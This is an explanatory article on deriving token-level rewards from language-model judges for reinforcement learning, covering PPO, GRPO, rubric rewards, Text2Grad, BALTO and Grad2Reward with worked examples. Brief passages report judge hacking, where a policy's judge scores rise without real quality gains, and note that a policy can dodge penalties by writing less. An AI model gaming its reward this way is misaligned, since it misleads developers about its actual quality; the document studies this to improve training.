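# Token-level rewards from language-model judges: how they are made, how well they track quality, and how they mislead training

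## What is a token-level reward, and why ask a language model for it?

A token-level reward is a number assigned to one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) in a text that a language model has produced. Developers use such numbers in reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more probable. Usually the whole answer gets one score. In mathematics or programming, a simple program can often supply it by comparing the answer with a key or running tests. No such program exists for a medical question or an essay, and the score often comes from a second language model, the judge. A judge can also write comments on particular lines, and researchers have found several ways to turn its output into separate rewards for individual tokens.

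In what follows, the policy is the model under training, and a response is one complete answer that it produces during training.

### Tokens as actions

Reinforcement learning developed around robots and game playing, so its terms need to be redefined for text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The state is the prompt plus everything the policy has produced so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state deterministically, so all the randomness lies in the policy's choice of tokens. The return from a given token is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the response. A discount factor can shrink the later rewards in that sum, but for language models it is commonly 1, which leaves them unchanged.

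A school algebra problem will serve as an example. It comes from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*: a fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator, and the task is to find the numerator. The answer is 14. Suppose the policy produces this:

1. Call the numerator x. The denominator is 3x − 7.
2. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. So 5x = 6x − 14.
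4. So x = −14.

Three lines are sound and the last has a slip of sign. What should training do with it?

The usual update follows the policy gradient, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, estimate by averaging over a batch of N sampled tokens:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy, with weights θ, gives to token a_t in state s_t. Moving the weights along the gradient of its logarithm makes that token more probable. The advantage, Â_t, multiplies this gradient and estimates how much better the token did than some baseline. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the size determines how strongly. The reward, whatever its source, affects the policy only through the advantage.

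Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm of that 2017 paper, gets the advantage with the help of a second network. This value model, V, estimates from the prompt and the text so far how much reward is still to come. Each token then has a surprise,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where r_t is the reward at that token and γ is the discount factor. The advantage is the token's own surprise plus the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ at each step (λ is a setting between 0 and 1). Say the value model puts the chance of success at 0.7 just before the stray minus sign and at 0.1 just after it. No reward arrives at that token, so without discounting its surprise is −0.6. The smaller λ is, the less of that −0.6 spills back onto the sound lines before it. PPO also clips the update, so that there is no incentive to move a token's probability more than about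 20% from its old value in one round.

A good value model would therefore locate the error even if the only reward came at the end, but such a model is hard to train. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and that a single reward on the last token makes it difficult to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

That paper's alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the value model. For each prompt it samples a group of responses (64 in the original experiments), scores each one, and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

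$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

This saves considerable memory because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, there is one fewer set of model weights to hold. But the right-hand side contains no t, so every token in a response gets the same advantage, regardless of its position.

### One number for every token

Suppose four responses to the fraction problem, one right and three wrong, get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the right response and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation, which is the square root, is 0.433. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

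So every token in the four lines above gets −0.58. The true equation 5x = 6x − 14 gets the same number as the false conclusion x = −14, and the update makes both less likely. If the correct response included a paragraph of rambling before it reached 14, every token of the rambling would get 1.73, and the update would make it more likely.

Giving every token in a response equal credit still works on average, but it takes many samples. The four advantages sum to zero, so if all four responses are equally long and open with the same line, the pushes on that line cancel. Mistakes appear mostly in wrong responses, so over many samples training discourages them. Yang and colleagues describe the return of a sampled response as an unbiased but high-variance estimate of a token's value. For example, a sound line that happens to appear only in two of the failures receives −0.58 twice in that round,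 and only further sampling can correct this.

A single reward for a whole response gives less guidance as the response gets longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. A grade-school mathematics solution runs to about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on a hard competition exam. In one reported setup for software repair, where the model issues commands and reads the results over some 64 turns, a run used about 131,000 tokens.

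A sparse reward is a single reward for the whole response. A dense reward is a set of separate rewards for tokens, spans (runs of consecutive tokens, such as a phrase or a line of code) or steps within the response. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) distinguish rewards by where they can be non-zero. An outcome-level reward is zero except at the last token, a step-level reward is zero except where a step ends, and a token-level reward can be non-zero at any token. They attribute the difficulty of credit assignment (deciding which parts of a response deserve credit or blame for the result) to the zero rewards.

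Dense rewards require someone or something to decide what each step is worth, and Yang and colleagues warn that every additional reward component gives the policy another way to exploit the reward. A sparse reward offers fewer ways to do so. On the algebra problem, where checking the final answer is easy and rarely gives the wrong result, a developer might reasonably accept equal credit for every token and draw more samples. The case for dense rewards is stronger when responses are long or samples take a lot of time or compute to generate.

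### Where no program can check the answer

Developers need a language model as judge when a task has no answer key. For example, a reply to a patient with chest pain can be accurate but incomplete, or it can cover everything but alarm the patient, and a developer can't detect these faults by comparing strings.

A rubric can make such a judgement more definite. It is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which the judge checks the response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models draft 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, and labelled each criterion by importance. In one version of their method, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, if a rubric has one essential criterion (weight 1.0), one important (0.7)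 and one optional (0.3), a response that meets only the essential and optional criteria gets a reward of 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. Another version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, did better.

The best version improved on a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 with no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria. That figure may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader in the test. The improvement of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, is smaller but less open to this doubt, because the exam has an answer key.

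Even an elaborate rubric ends in one number per response, which GRPO spreads evenly across its tokens. The judge's final decision or score, for a response or for one criterion, is its verdict, and its written comments are a critique. Critiques are attractive here because they can show where an error is, which the verdict does not. For example, a critique of the algebra response might read "the last line has the wrong sign".

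Neither output is a gold label, which is a trusted measure of quality, such as a known correct answer, that researchers use to check the judge. Training against a judge therefore risks judge hacking, in which the judge's scores rise without a matching rise in the quality they are meant to measure. For example, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) saw a weak judge's scores climb while those of a stronger panel levelled off.

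### From human markers to model judges

People did this marking first. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked workers to mark the irrelevant, false and incomplete parts of answers to factual questions, then trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence, or part of one, contained an error. The reward models for irrelevance and falsehood therefore scored those larger units and placed the reward on the last token of each. In a companion experiment on toxic text, the average worst-case toxicity score was 0.081 with a reward after every sentence and 0.130 with one reward for the whole text. The texts were at most 48 tokens long. The scores came from an existing toxicity classifier, so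 the result supports dense rewards in general more than human marking.

Lightman and colleagues did the same for reasoning, on a much larger scale. Their annotators labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The team used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a response, and then had it choose the best of many candidate solutions. On a set of recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The study is a standard reference for step-level rewards, but it did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. It is therefore evidence that step labels make a better checker, but it did not test whether they make a better policy.

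Human marking was too expensive to do much more of it. Wu and colleagues paid about 1.65 dollars per example, each of which took a worker about six minutes, and because the policy changes as it trains, its new responses have to be marked too. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, objected to this cost and to the narrowness of the resulting reward models, which tended to work for only one task. They prompted GPT-3.5 to pick out the good and bad spans instead, and in a second setting had Llama 2 mark its own output. Using a model as a judge has since become very cheap. In a training run described in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about 12 dollars for 50 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt, or about a tenth of a cent for each of the 12,800 responses. At the rate Wu and colleagues paid, human marking of that many responses would have cost about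 21,000 dollars, though checking a response against a rubric is a different job from marking its errors.

According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels in mathematics still come mostly from people or from sampled continuations, rather than from language-model judges. In the sampling method, a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the label reflects how often the answer is right. *LeanPRM* takes its own labels from software that checks formal proofs, which works only where there is a proof to check.

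### Four ways to make the conversion

The most literal way to get token-level rewards from a judge is to mark the parts of the response that its critique discusses. In *Text2Grad* (2025), the judge comments on the response, a further step matches each comment to the words it concerns, and those words receive a positive or negative reward. For the algebra response, "x = −14" might get −1 and everything else 0.

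Token-level rewards can also come from dividing the judge's single score among the tokens, without a critique. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses the judge's gradients to measure how strongly each token of the response influenced the judge's decision, then gives each token a proportional share of the score.

Another method compares token probabilities with and without feedback. The training code shows the policy a comment on its response, then runs the same response through the policy again, now acting as a self-teacher, and records how each token's probability changes. Each token's training signal is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the minus sign in the last line had a probability of 0.6 before the comment and 0.1 after it, its signal is about −1.8. Tokens whose probability barely changes get a signal near zero.

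The remaining approach is to score each step. A judge labels each line right (1) or wrong (0), here 1, 1, 1, 0, and the algorithm adds up the labels to compute advantages. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) tried this with a single model that alternates between reasoning and criticising its reasoning. Adding the step rewards raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 1.2% but lowered the share solved at least once in eight attempts by 0.5%.

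## How does a written critique become a reward on particular words?

The judge quotes the words it is praising or criticising, and an ordinary program finds those quotes in the response and gives their tokens a number. This works well when the fault is a wrong figure or an insult, but badly when something is missing, because the judge has nothing to quote.

### Two quotes in ten tokens

Suppose the policy must summarise a long online post by someone who has written a 200-page novel and fears that publishers will reject it. The policy writes "An author wrote a 200-page novel and needs an editor". For simplicity, we count each word as one token.

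The judge reads the finished summary next to the post and writes a critique noting that the part about the novel is accurate, but the fear of rejection is missing and the last few words are about a side issue. It quotes one good span, "wrote a 200-page novel", and one bad span, "needs an editor". The program finds both quotes in the summary and gives +1 to every token in the good span, −1 to every token in the bad one and 0 to the rest. The bottom row gives each token's undiscounted return.

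| Token | An | author | wrote | a | 200-page | novel | and | needs | an | editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Return | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The returns differ considerably from the marks. The word "and" has no mark, but its return is −3, as low as any in the table. This is fairly reasonable, because "and" is where the summary turned to the editor when it could have turned to the fear of rejection. The return of −2 on "novel" is less reasonable, because the judge praised that word and it did not help cause the bad ending.

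The length of the quoted spans also affects the total. Here the marks add up to +1, so the summary is scored as slightly good even though it missed the main point of the post. If the judge had quoted only "novel" as the good span, the total would have been −2.

PPO's value model can undo some of this. Suppose it predicts a return of −0.5 just before "novel", because a good mark will probably be followed by penalties, and −1.2 just after. With a mark of +1 on "novel", the temporal-difference error is 1 − 1.2 + 0.5, or +0.3. If λ is 0, this error is the token's advantage, and the update makes "novel" a little more likely. If λ is 1, the advantage is the actual return of −2 minus the predicted −0.5, or −1.5, and the update makes "novel" less likely. The same marks can therefore make a word more or less likely depending on λ, a PPO setting unrelated to the judge.

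### An early version with a frozen judge

Cao and colleagues built an early form of this pipeline in January 2024 and named it RELC, for Rewards from Language model Critique. They kept the judge's weights fixed while the policy trained. In the judge's prompt, they defined the task and the faults to look for, gave three worked examples, and asked for the shortest quoted span that captured each fault.

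RELC adds the marks to an environment score, which is a single score for the whole response from a separate model such as a classifier:

$$r_t = \alpha_1\, r_t^{\text{env}} + \alpha_2\, r_t^{\text{mark}}.$$

The environment score is applied only at the last token, while the judge's marks can apply to any token. The environment score's weight, α₁, was 1 throughout. The marks' weight, α₂, was 0.2 for sentiment and 0.5 for detoxification, although an appendix to the paper lists 0.2 for both. At a weight of 0.2, a three-token phrase marked as negative lowers the total by 0.6. In one example from the paper, a sentence has an environment score of −2, so the marks there are a fairly small correction.

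In the sentiment task, a small model, GPT-2 Large, learned to continue text in a positive tone, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Its continuations of negative prompts were positive 59.1% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO with the environment score alone. On neutral prompts, which left little room to improve, the figures were 95.6% and 94.1%.

The detoxification results are stronger. The environment score was one minus the toxicity reported by Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and the judge marked only toxic spans. The probability that at least one of 25 sampled continuations of a test prompt was toxic was 0.7% with the judge's marks and 4.4% without them. When Llama 2 7B served as both policy and judge, the figures were 3.7% and 12.5%, so the gain did not depend on a stronger model as judge. RELC also beat the sentence-by-sentence toxicity rewards of Wu and colleagues in their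 own setting, with an average worst-case toxicity of 0.050 against 0.081.

A policy trained only on the judge's marks reached a higher environment score than a policy trained only on that score. Knowing which words were toxic seems to have helped more than knowing exactly how toxic the whole text was. Toxicity is a favourable case, though, because the fault often lies in a few easily identified words. To check that the placement of the marks was responsible, Cao and colleagues also placed marks at random, at the rate the judge normally used them, and found that these did not help.

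The results on summarisation were more mixed. The environment score came from a reward model trained on human preferences, and adding the judge's marks raised the average score on the test set from 3.25 to 3.88. But the policy was trained on that score, and the overlap with human reference summaries fell. The judge also received the score, with instructions to mark fewer faults when it was high, so its marks partly reflected the same score. A human evaluation of 200 summaries is better evidence. Its five raters scored RELC above plain PPO on coverage, coherence and factual accuracy.

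### Text2Grad: training a model to write the marks

Calling a large commercial model on every response is slow, and RELC's judge cannot adapt to the task. *Text2Grad* (May 2025, revised January 2026) trains a smaller model to judge responses instead.

GPT-4o first annotates several thousand responses. For a summary, it identifies the main points of the post and which of them the summary captures. It then writes a one-paragraph critique and quotes up to two good phrases and two bad ones, all of which the critique must support. For code, GPT-4o also receives whether the program passed its tests and, if it failed, the error output. Annotating three datasets cost about $73 in total.

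Next, the developers fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce GPT-4o's critique and list of spans in a single pass. On summaries, only 58% of the tokens it marks as bad were also marked as bad by GPT-4o. This 8B model is the judge during reinforcement learning. It reads each new response, and a program converts its spans into token rewards of +1, −1 or 0. PPO trains on these rewards and a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with no separate environment score. Each training step takes 9 to 11% longer than in ordinary PPO.

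The table compares the result with PPO trained on one score per response. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human summary. The code figure is the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across four Python benchmarks. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a language model to grade answers, while ARC-Challenge is a science exam with an answer key.

| Task and measure | Without reinforcement learning | PPO | *Text2Grad* without reasoning | *Text2Grad* |
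|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code, average % solved | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| Questions, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| Questions, ARC-Challenge | 80.5 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Questions, MT-Bench | 6.87 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

The gain over PPO on summaries is 2.9 points of ROUGE-L. (The paper's text gives 6.7, but that is the gain over DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.) The gain on code averages 3.6 points, with 5.8 on MBPP+, a benchmark with extra test cases, and only 0.6 on HumanEval+. The gains on question answering are smaller.

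The column without reasoning is an ablation in which GPT-4o listed its spans without first reasoning and writing a critique. On code, the resulting policy solved 59.2% of problems, fewer than the untrained model. On summaries and two of the three question-answering measures, the version without reasoning still beat PPO. A likely explanation is that plausible guesses about which phrases in a summary are weak do some good, but similar guesses about which line of a program is faulty often punish working code.

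*Text2Grad* also tested how to spread a mark within a span. Giving every token the same mark worked best. Giving nouns and verbs more weight lowered ROUGE-L to 0.237, and giving early tokens more weight lowered it to 0.253. Human feedback matched to spans in the same way reached 0.286, practically the same as GPT-4o's 0.291.

The gain over PPO may not come entirely from placing the reward on particular words, because the two methods also had different information. On code, for example, the PPO baseline learned from pairs of passing and failing programs, while GPT-4o was given the error output when it explained each failure. A cleaner test would add up the same marks and give the total as a reward at the last token.

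Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on answers with citations in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*. Their rewards came from string matching and a model that checks whether a passage supports a sentence, so there was no critique. They compared putting each reward on the sentence or citation it concerned with giving the sum of the rewards at the end. Placing the rewards separately scored better on almost every measure, but the advantage was smaller in reinforcement learning than when they used the rewards to select good examples for ordinary fine-tuning. So placement probably accounts for some of *Text2Grad*'s gain, and GPT-4o's richer feedback for some of the rest.

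### When the quote doesn't fit

If a judge misquotes the response, the program can't find the quoted words. *Text2Grad*'s prompts for question answering require exact quotes, and the developers filter out any that don't match. The share of unmatched quotes was 0.9% for code, 1.3% for summaries and 2.5% for question answering. These rates seem to describe GPT-4o's annotations, and the 8B judge may do worse. An unmatched quote is a mild problem, because the tokens it should have marked keep a reward of 0.

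GPT-4o and Llama divide text into tokens differently, so token positions from one can't be used for the other. The program therefore finds the quote's first and last characters in the raw text, then works out which of the policy's tokens lie between them. Where the boundaries don't match, the affected text gets a reward of 0.

A quote that appears several times in the response is more dangerous than one that doesn't appear at all, because the search finds a match but may mark the wrong place. *Text2Grad* prints a program that checks whether a file name is valid, and the line `return 'No'` appears in it four times. If the judge quotes only that line, a simple search stops at the first occurrence. If that occurrence is correct, the policy learns to avoid working code. A longer quote would be unique, but it would also mark more tokens that have nothing to do with the fault.

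Two quotes can also overlap, as when the judge praises a phrase but criticizes part of it. In *Text2Grad*'s pseudocode, each span overwrites earlier ones, so the overlapping words take the label of the last span listed. A fixed rule is safer, and *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) always uses the bad label.

Asking for a line or step number avoids the search and may be easier for the model. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that quoting the exact faulty text was harder for models than naming a step. In 58.3% of cases, models asked to quote chose a place after the one picked by the stronger models used as a reference, and so missed the root of the error. A late mark is still of some use if the training algorithm uses returns, because earlier tokens also receive the penalty, as "and" did in the summary. It does far more harm in a method that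 updates only on the marked words.

### How much of a false sentence is false?

Li and colleagues designed BALTO, one of those methods, for answers that have to stick to a supplied document. Their judge extracts each factual claim from the response, checks it against the document, and narrows every false claim down to the words that make it false. If a response contains "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" and only the figure is wrong, only "11.4%" gets a negative mark.

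On a set of financial questions, false tokens made up an average of 2.8% of a response, but in 94.7% of groups of eight responses, at least one response contained something false. Penalizing whole responses would therefore affect almost every prompt and penalize mostly true statements, which is a good reason to target only the false tokens.

BALTO also skips the return and sets advantages directly. Each false token gets −1. If a response has N⁻ false tokens and N⁺ tokens in true claims, each token in a true claim gets N⁻/N⁺, so the advantages sum to zero. All other tokens get 0. The ten-word summary has three bad tokens and four good ones, so this rule would give each good token +0.75. The word "and" would get 0, and "novel" would still get a positive advantage.

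The ablations show that this kind of training is sensitive to which tokens are rewarded or penalised, and by how much. Li and colleagues multiplied the share of responses free of false claims by a score for how much information the responses kept. BALTO scored 53.6 on this measure for the financial questions. Penalising whole false claims instead of only the false words lowered the score to 38.6. Giving every true token a fixed +1 lowered it to 38.4, because only half of the policy's responses were free of false claims, though they kept plenty of information.

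They also deliberately corrupted the marks. Leaving a fifth of the false tokens unpenalized lowered the combined score only to 48.7, while giving a fifth of the true tokens a negative mark lowered it to 33.2. So for a judge of this kind, missing some errors is better than penalizing correct text.

Language models gave all of these scores, but another test set has known answers. BALTO's accuracy on that set was 80.2%, compared with 74.4% for the best version that used one reward per response and 70.6% before training.

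In another ablation, using only negative marks lowered the information score on the financial questions from 57.9 to 36.1. A policy can avoid every negative mark by writing less, and a method that marks words cannot mark words that were left out.

### Faults with no words to mark

Omissions cause trouble at two stages. The judge has to notice that something is missing, and then the reward has to go somewhere.

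Judges are bad at noticing missing facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate clinical notes written from consultation transcripts and either removed a fact or added or altered one. They then checked whether a judge scored the damaged note below the intact one. A judge that guessed would do so half the time. Across eight judge setups, the rate was 79 to 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50 to 63% for missing ones. Rewording the prompt or asking the judge eight times did not make the judge usable on single notes.

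A plausible reason is that a missing fact leaves no words for the model to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested language models on finding passages that had been removed from a document, and inserting a visible placeholder at each gap improved their performance by 41.9% on average. Placeholders can't help a judge find omissions during training, because inserting them requires already knowing where the omissions are.

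Fox and colleagues got better results by having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones. Another, which did everything in one prompt, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions did far better than the original judges but still missed most omissions. The exact rates will vary, because the original judges had no room for extended reasoning and a second family of models did somewhat better on single notes. However, the gap between detecting added facts and detecting missing ones appeared in both families.

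Even a judge that finds the omission has no token to mark. *Text2Grad* handles this by penalizing phrases that are in the summary. Its prompt for summaries counts a phrase as bad if more important content could replace it, which is why "needs an editor" got −1 in the ten-word summary, although nothing in those words is false. The update makes the phrase less likely, but it doesn't specifically steer the policy toward mentioning the fear of rejection. The policy has to produce that by chance in a later sample.

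The same thing happens in *Text2Grad*'s case study on code. The task is to decide whether two strings of brackets can be joined, in either order, so that all the brackets match. The policy's program never tests either joined string. The judge's critique correctly identifies this omission, but the negative marks go on an existing loop over the first string. The loop was a reasonable target in this case because the correct program needed something else in its place, and the trained policy's program passed the tests. If every line had been correct and only a final check had been missing, the same approach would have penalized a correct line.

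Huang and colleagues instead assigned the penalty for omissions to the end-of-sequence token, with which the policy stops writing. Using a list of key facts for each question, they gave this token +0.2 for every fact in the answer and −0.2 for every fact missing from it. An answer with three of five facts would get +0.2 in total. This placement is sensible because an omission becomes final when the policy stops writing. But when the return has no discount, a reward on the last token also counts in full toward the return of every earlier token, so for omissions the method amounts to going back to one reward for the whole response.

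### Marking by minimal edits

A correction can also locate a fault without quoting it. In *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a model to repair wrong solutions while changing as few words as possible. They trained it on examples from Claude 2 and gave it the correct solution as a reference.

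The rewards come from the repairing model's token probabilities. If the model gives a token of the original response probability p, the token's reward is p − 0.5, limited to between −0.1 and 0 for a wrong solution and between 0 and 0.5 for a correct one. In the algebra response that ended in "x = −14", the model might give the stray minus sign a probability of 0.05. This yields −0.45, which the lower limit reduces to a small penalty of −0.1. The other tokens would get 0, because a probability such as 0.98 yields 0.48, which is above the upper limit.

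Unlike a quote, an edit can show which words are missing and where they belong. Those words are not in the policy's response, so they cannot receive a reward. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained the policy to imitate the repaired solution, with extra weight on the tokens that the repair had replaced or added.

With 13-billion-parameter models, the full method averaged 44.3% on four sets of mathematics problems, against 40.9% for PPO with one reward per response. The token-level rewards may have contributed little to this gain. In the ablation, removing the token-level supervision changed accuracy by less than one point on each of the four test sets, and accuracy rose slightly on one. Removing the imitation, by contrast, cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 58.2% to 7.4%.

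## How is one verdict divided among the tokens of a response?

A judge that answers only yes or no gives no comments to match to parts of the response, but its answer still depends on some words more than others. *Grad2Reward* measures this dependence with the judge's gradients and divides the reward accordingly. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate classifier to predict which tokens each rubric criterion concerns. Neither method can correct a wrong verdict. Their results also depend on how the training code converts token rewards into advantages, and some effects of that conversion are unrelated to the judge.

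### Tracing the verdict back to the words

Researchers first divided scores this way with reward models, which output a number. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) divides the score in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which control how much each token feeds into the prediction. *RED* (2024) takes the reward model's score after every token and credits each token with the change in score. If the score is 0.2 before a token and 0.7 after it, the token gets a reward of 0.5.

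*Grad2Reward* uses a language-model judge that checks one criterion at a time and outputs True or False. Suppose the criterion is "tells the patient to seek emergency care", and the policy answers a question about chest pain with "Get emergency care now". Each word again counts as one token. The judge outputs True, so the response gets a reward of 1.

Inside the judge, each token starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The training code computes how fast the log-probability of the verdict changes with each number. These rates are the token's gradient. Multiplying each number by its rate and adding the products gives the token's attribution score, b_t. For an embedding of (0.5, −1.0) with a gradient of (0.4, −0.3), the score is 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.5.

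This score estimates how much the log-probability would fall if zeros replaced the embedding. A fall of 0.5 would take a verdict with a probability of 0.9 down to about 0.55. The estimate is a first-order approximation, because it assumes that the rate of change stays the same all the way to zero. Under that assumption, the scores of all T tokens add up to the difference between the real response and a blank one:

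$$\log p(z \mid e_1,\dots,e_T) - \log p(z \mid 0,\dots,0) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t,$$

where z is the verdict and e_t is the embedding of token t. A softmax then turns the scores into shares, and each token gets its share of the reward r:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}, \qquad r_t = \alpha_t\, r.$$

If the four words have scores of 0, 1.79, 0.69 and 0 and the temperature τ is 1, their shares are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Because the shares are always positive, "Get" and "now" each receive a tenth of the reward although their scores are zero, and a word that made the verdict less likely would still receive a smaller share instead of a penalty.

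Each token's share depends heavily on the temperature. Halving it would give "emergency" a share of 0.86, and doubling it would give 0.42. The paper's list of training settings doesn't include the temperature. A token's share also tends to shrink as the response gets longer. At a temperature of 1, a token that scores 1.79 gets only 1.2% of the reward in a 500-token response where every other token scores 0.

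The blank reference point is another arbitrary choice, since a judge never receives an all-zero embedding in ordinary use. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared several reference points. They divided the scores of a process reward model by the same first-order method and trained a 7B model on mathematics. Giving every token the undivided score of its step gave an average accuracy of 50.6% on seven benchmarks. Dividing the score raised this to 53.8% with a padding token as the reference, but only to 51.4% with the zero embedding. Most of the gain therefore depended on the reference point, and *Grad2Reward* uses the zero embedding, the weaker of these two.

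### A frozen copy of the policy as judge

*Grad2Reward* uses a copy of the policy from before training as its judge and keeps the copy's weights fixed. The rationale is that language models are often better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. Fixed weights also keep the verdicts consistent as the policy changes. Conveniently, the judge and the policy always split text into the same tokens.

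The judge gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first. This is probably a limitation, because judges often do better when they reason before deciding. But if the judge reasoned first, the verdict would depend partly on that reasoning, and a gradient can't pass back through sampled words. The attribution scores would miss any influence the response had through the reasoning.

### Why the last word loses out

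*Grad2Reward* computes a return for every token. It then pools the returns of all tokens in all responses to a prompt and normalises them as GRPO does, using the pool's mean and standard deviation.

Suppose the group has one other response, "Rest until it passes", which fails the criterion. Its four tokens each have a reward and a return of 0. Across both responses, the eight returns have a mean of 0.2875 and a standard deviation of 0.395.

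| Token | Get | emergency | care | now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reward | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Return | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Advantage | +1.80 | +1.55 | +0.03 | −0.47 |

Each token of the failed response gets −0.73. Ordinary GRPO would give +1 to every token of the better response and −1 to every token of the worse one.

The update makes "now" less likely, although the word belongs to the better response and is good advice for someone with chest pain. This happens only because "now" comes last, when little of the reward remains. "Get" has the same share but receives the highest advantage in the table. Even if all four words had contributed equally to the judge's verdict, the last one would have an advantage of −0.17.

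This problem and those that follow come from working through the published formulas. They are not experimental findings, and their practical importance is unknown.

The other response's length can change a token's advantage. If the failed response had 20 tokens instead of four, the pooled mean would fall to 0.096, and "now" would get a slightly positive advantage. The last token is normally the end-of-sequence token, so if the code includes it, training may discourage the policy from stopping, which could make responses longer.

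As the judge becomes more confident, the reward is divided more evenly among the tokens, which makes the division less informative. When a judge chooses between two answers, the gradient of the log-probability is proportional to the probability of the answer it didn't give. If the judge in the example had been 50% sure, becoming 99% sure would shrink all four scores by a factor of 50. At the same temperature, every share would then lie between 0.24 and 0.26.

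A response that fails a criterion earns no reward for it, so the method has nothing to divide among the tokens. All four words of "Rest until it passes" get the same −0.73, and the method doesn't locate the bad advice. A rubric can partly avoid this by listing the fault, such as "tells the patient to wait", as a criterion with a negative weight. If the judge finds that the response meets this criterion, the method divides the penalty among the tokens as it would a reward. However, whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate the fault.

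### Results on medical and academic questions

The table gives scores on HealthBench (the set of clinical conversations) and ResearchQA (academic questions from 75 fields, with criteria taken from survey articles). The RuscaRL method uses the rubric to guide the policy's exploration but still gives one reward per response.

| Policy | Test set | Untrained | GRPO | RuscaRL | *Grad2Reward* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
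| Qwen2.5 1.5B | HealthBench | 32.2 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ResearchQA | 41.2 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HealthBench | 44.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ResearchQA | 59.9 | 63.2 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HealthBench | 45.5 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ResearchQA | 63.3 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

A larger language model, Qwen3 30B, graded these answers. With a second grader and two more test sets, *Grad2Reward* beat GRPO in all 24 comparisons. It also matched GRPO's performance in a little over half the training steps. Its gains were 3 to 5 points on HealthBench but only 0.4 to 3 points on ResearchQA.

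Replacing the frozen copy with a much larger judge made little difference. With the 1.5B policy, using Qwen3 30B as the training judge raised the HealthBench score from 44.5 to 45.9 and the ResearchQA score from 55.0 to 55.4.

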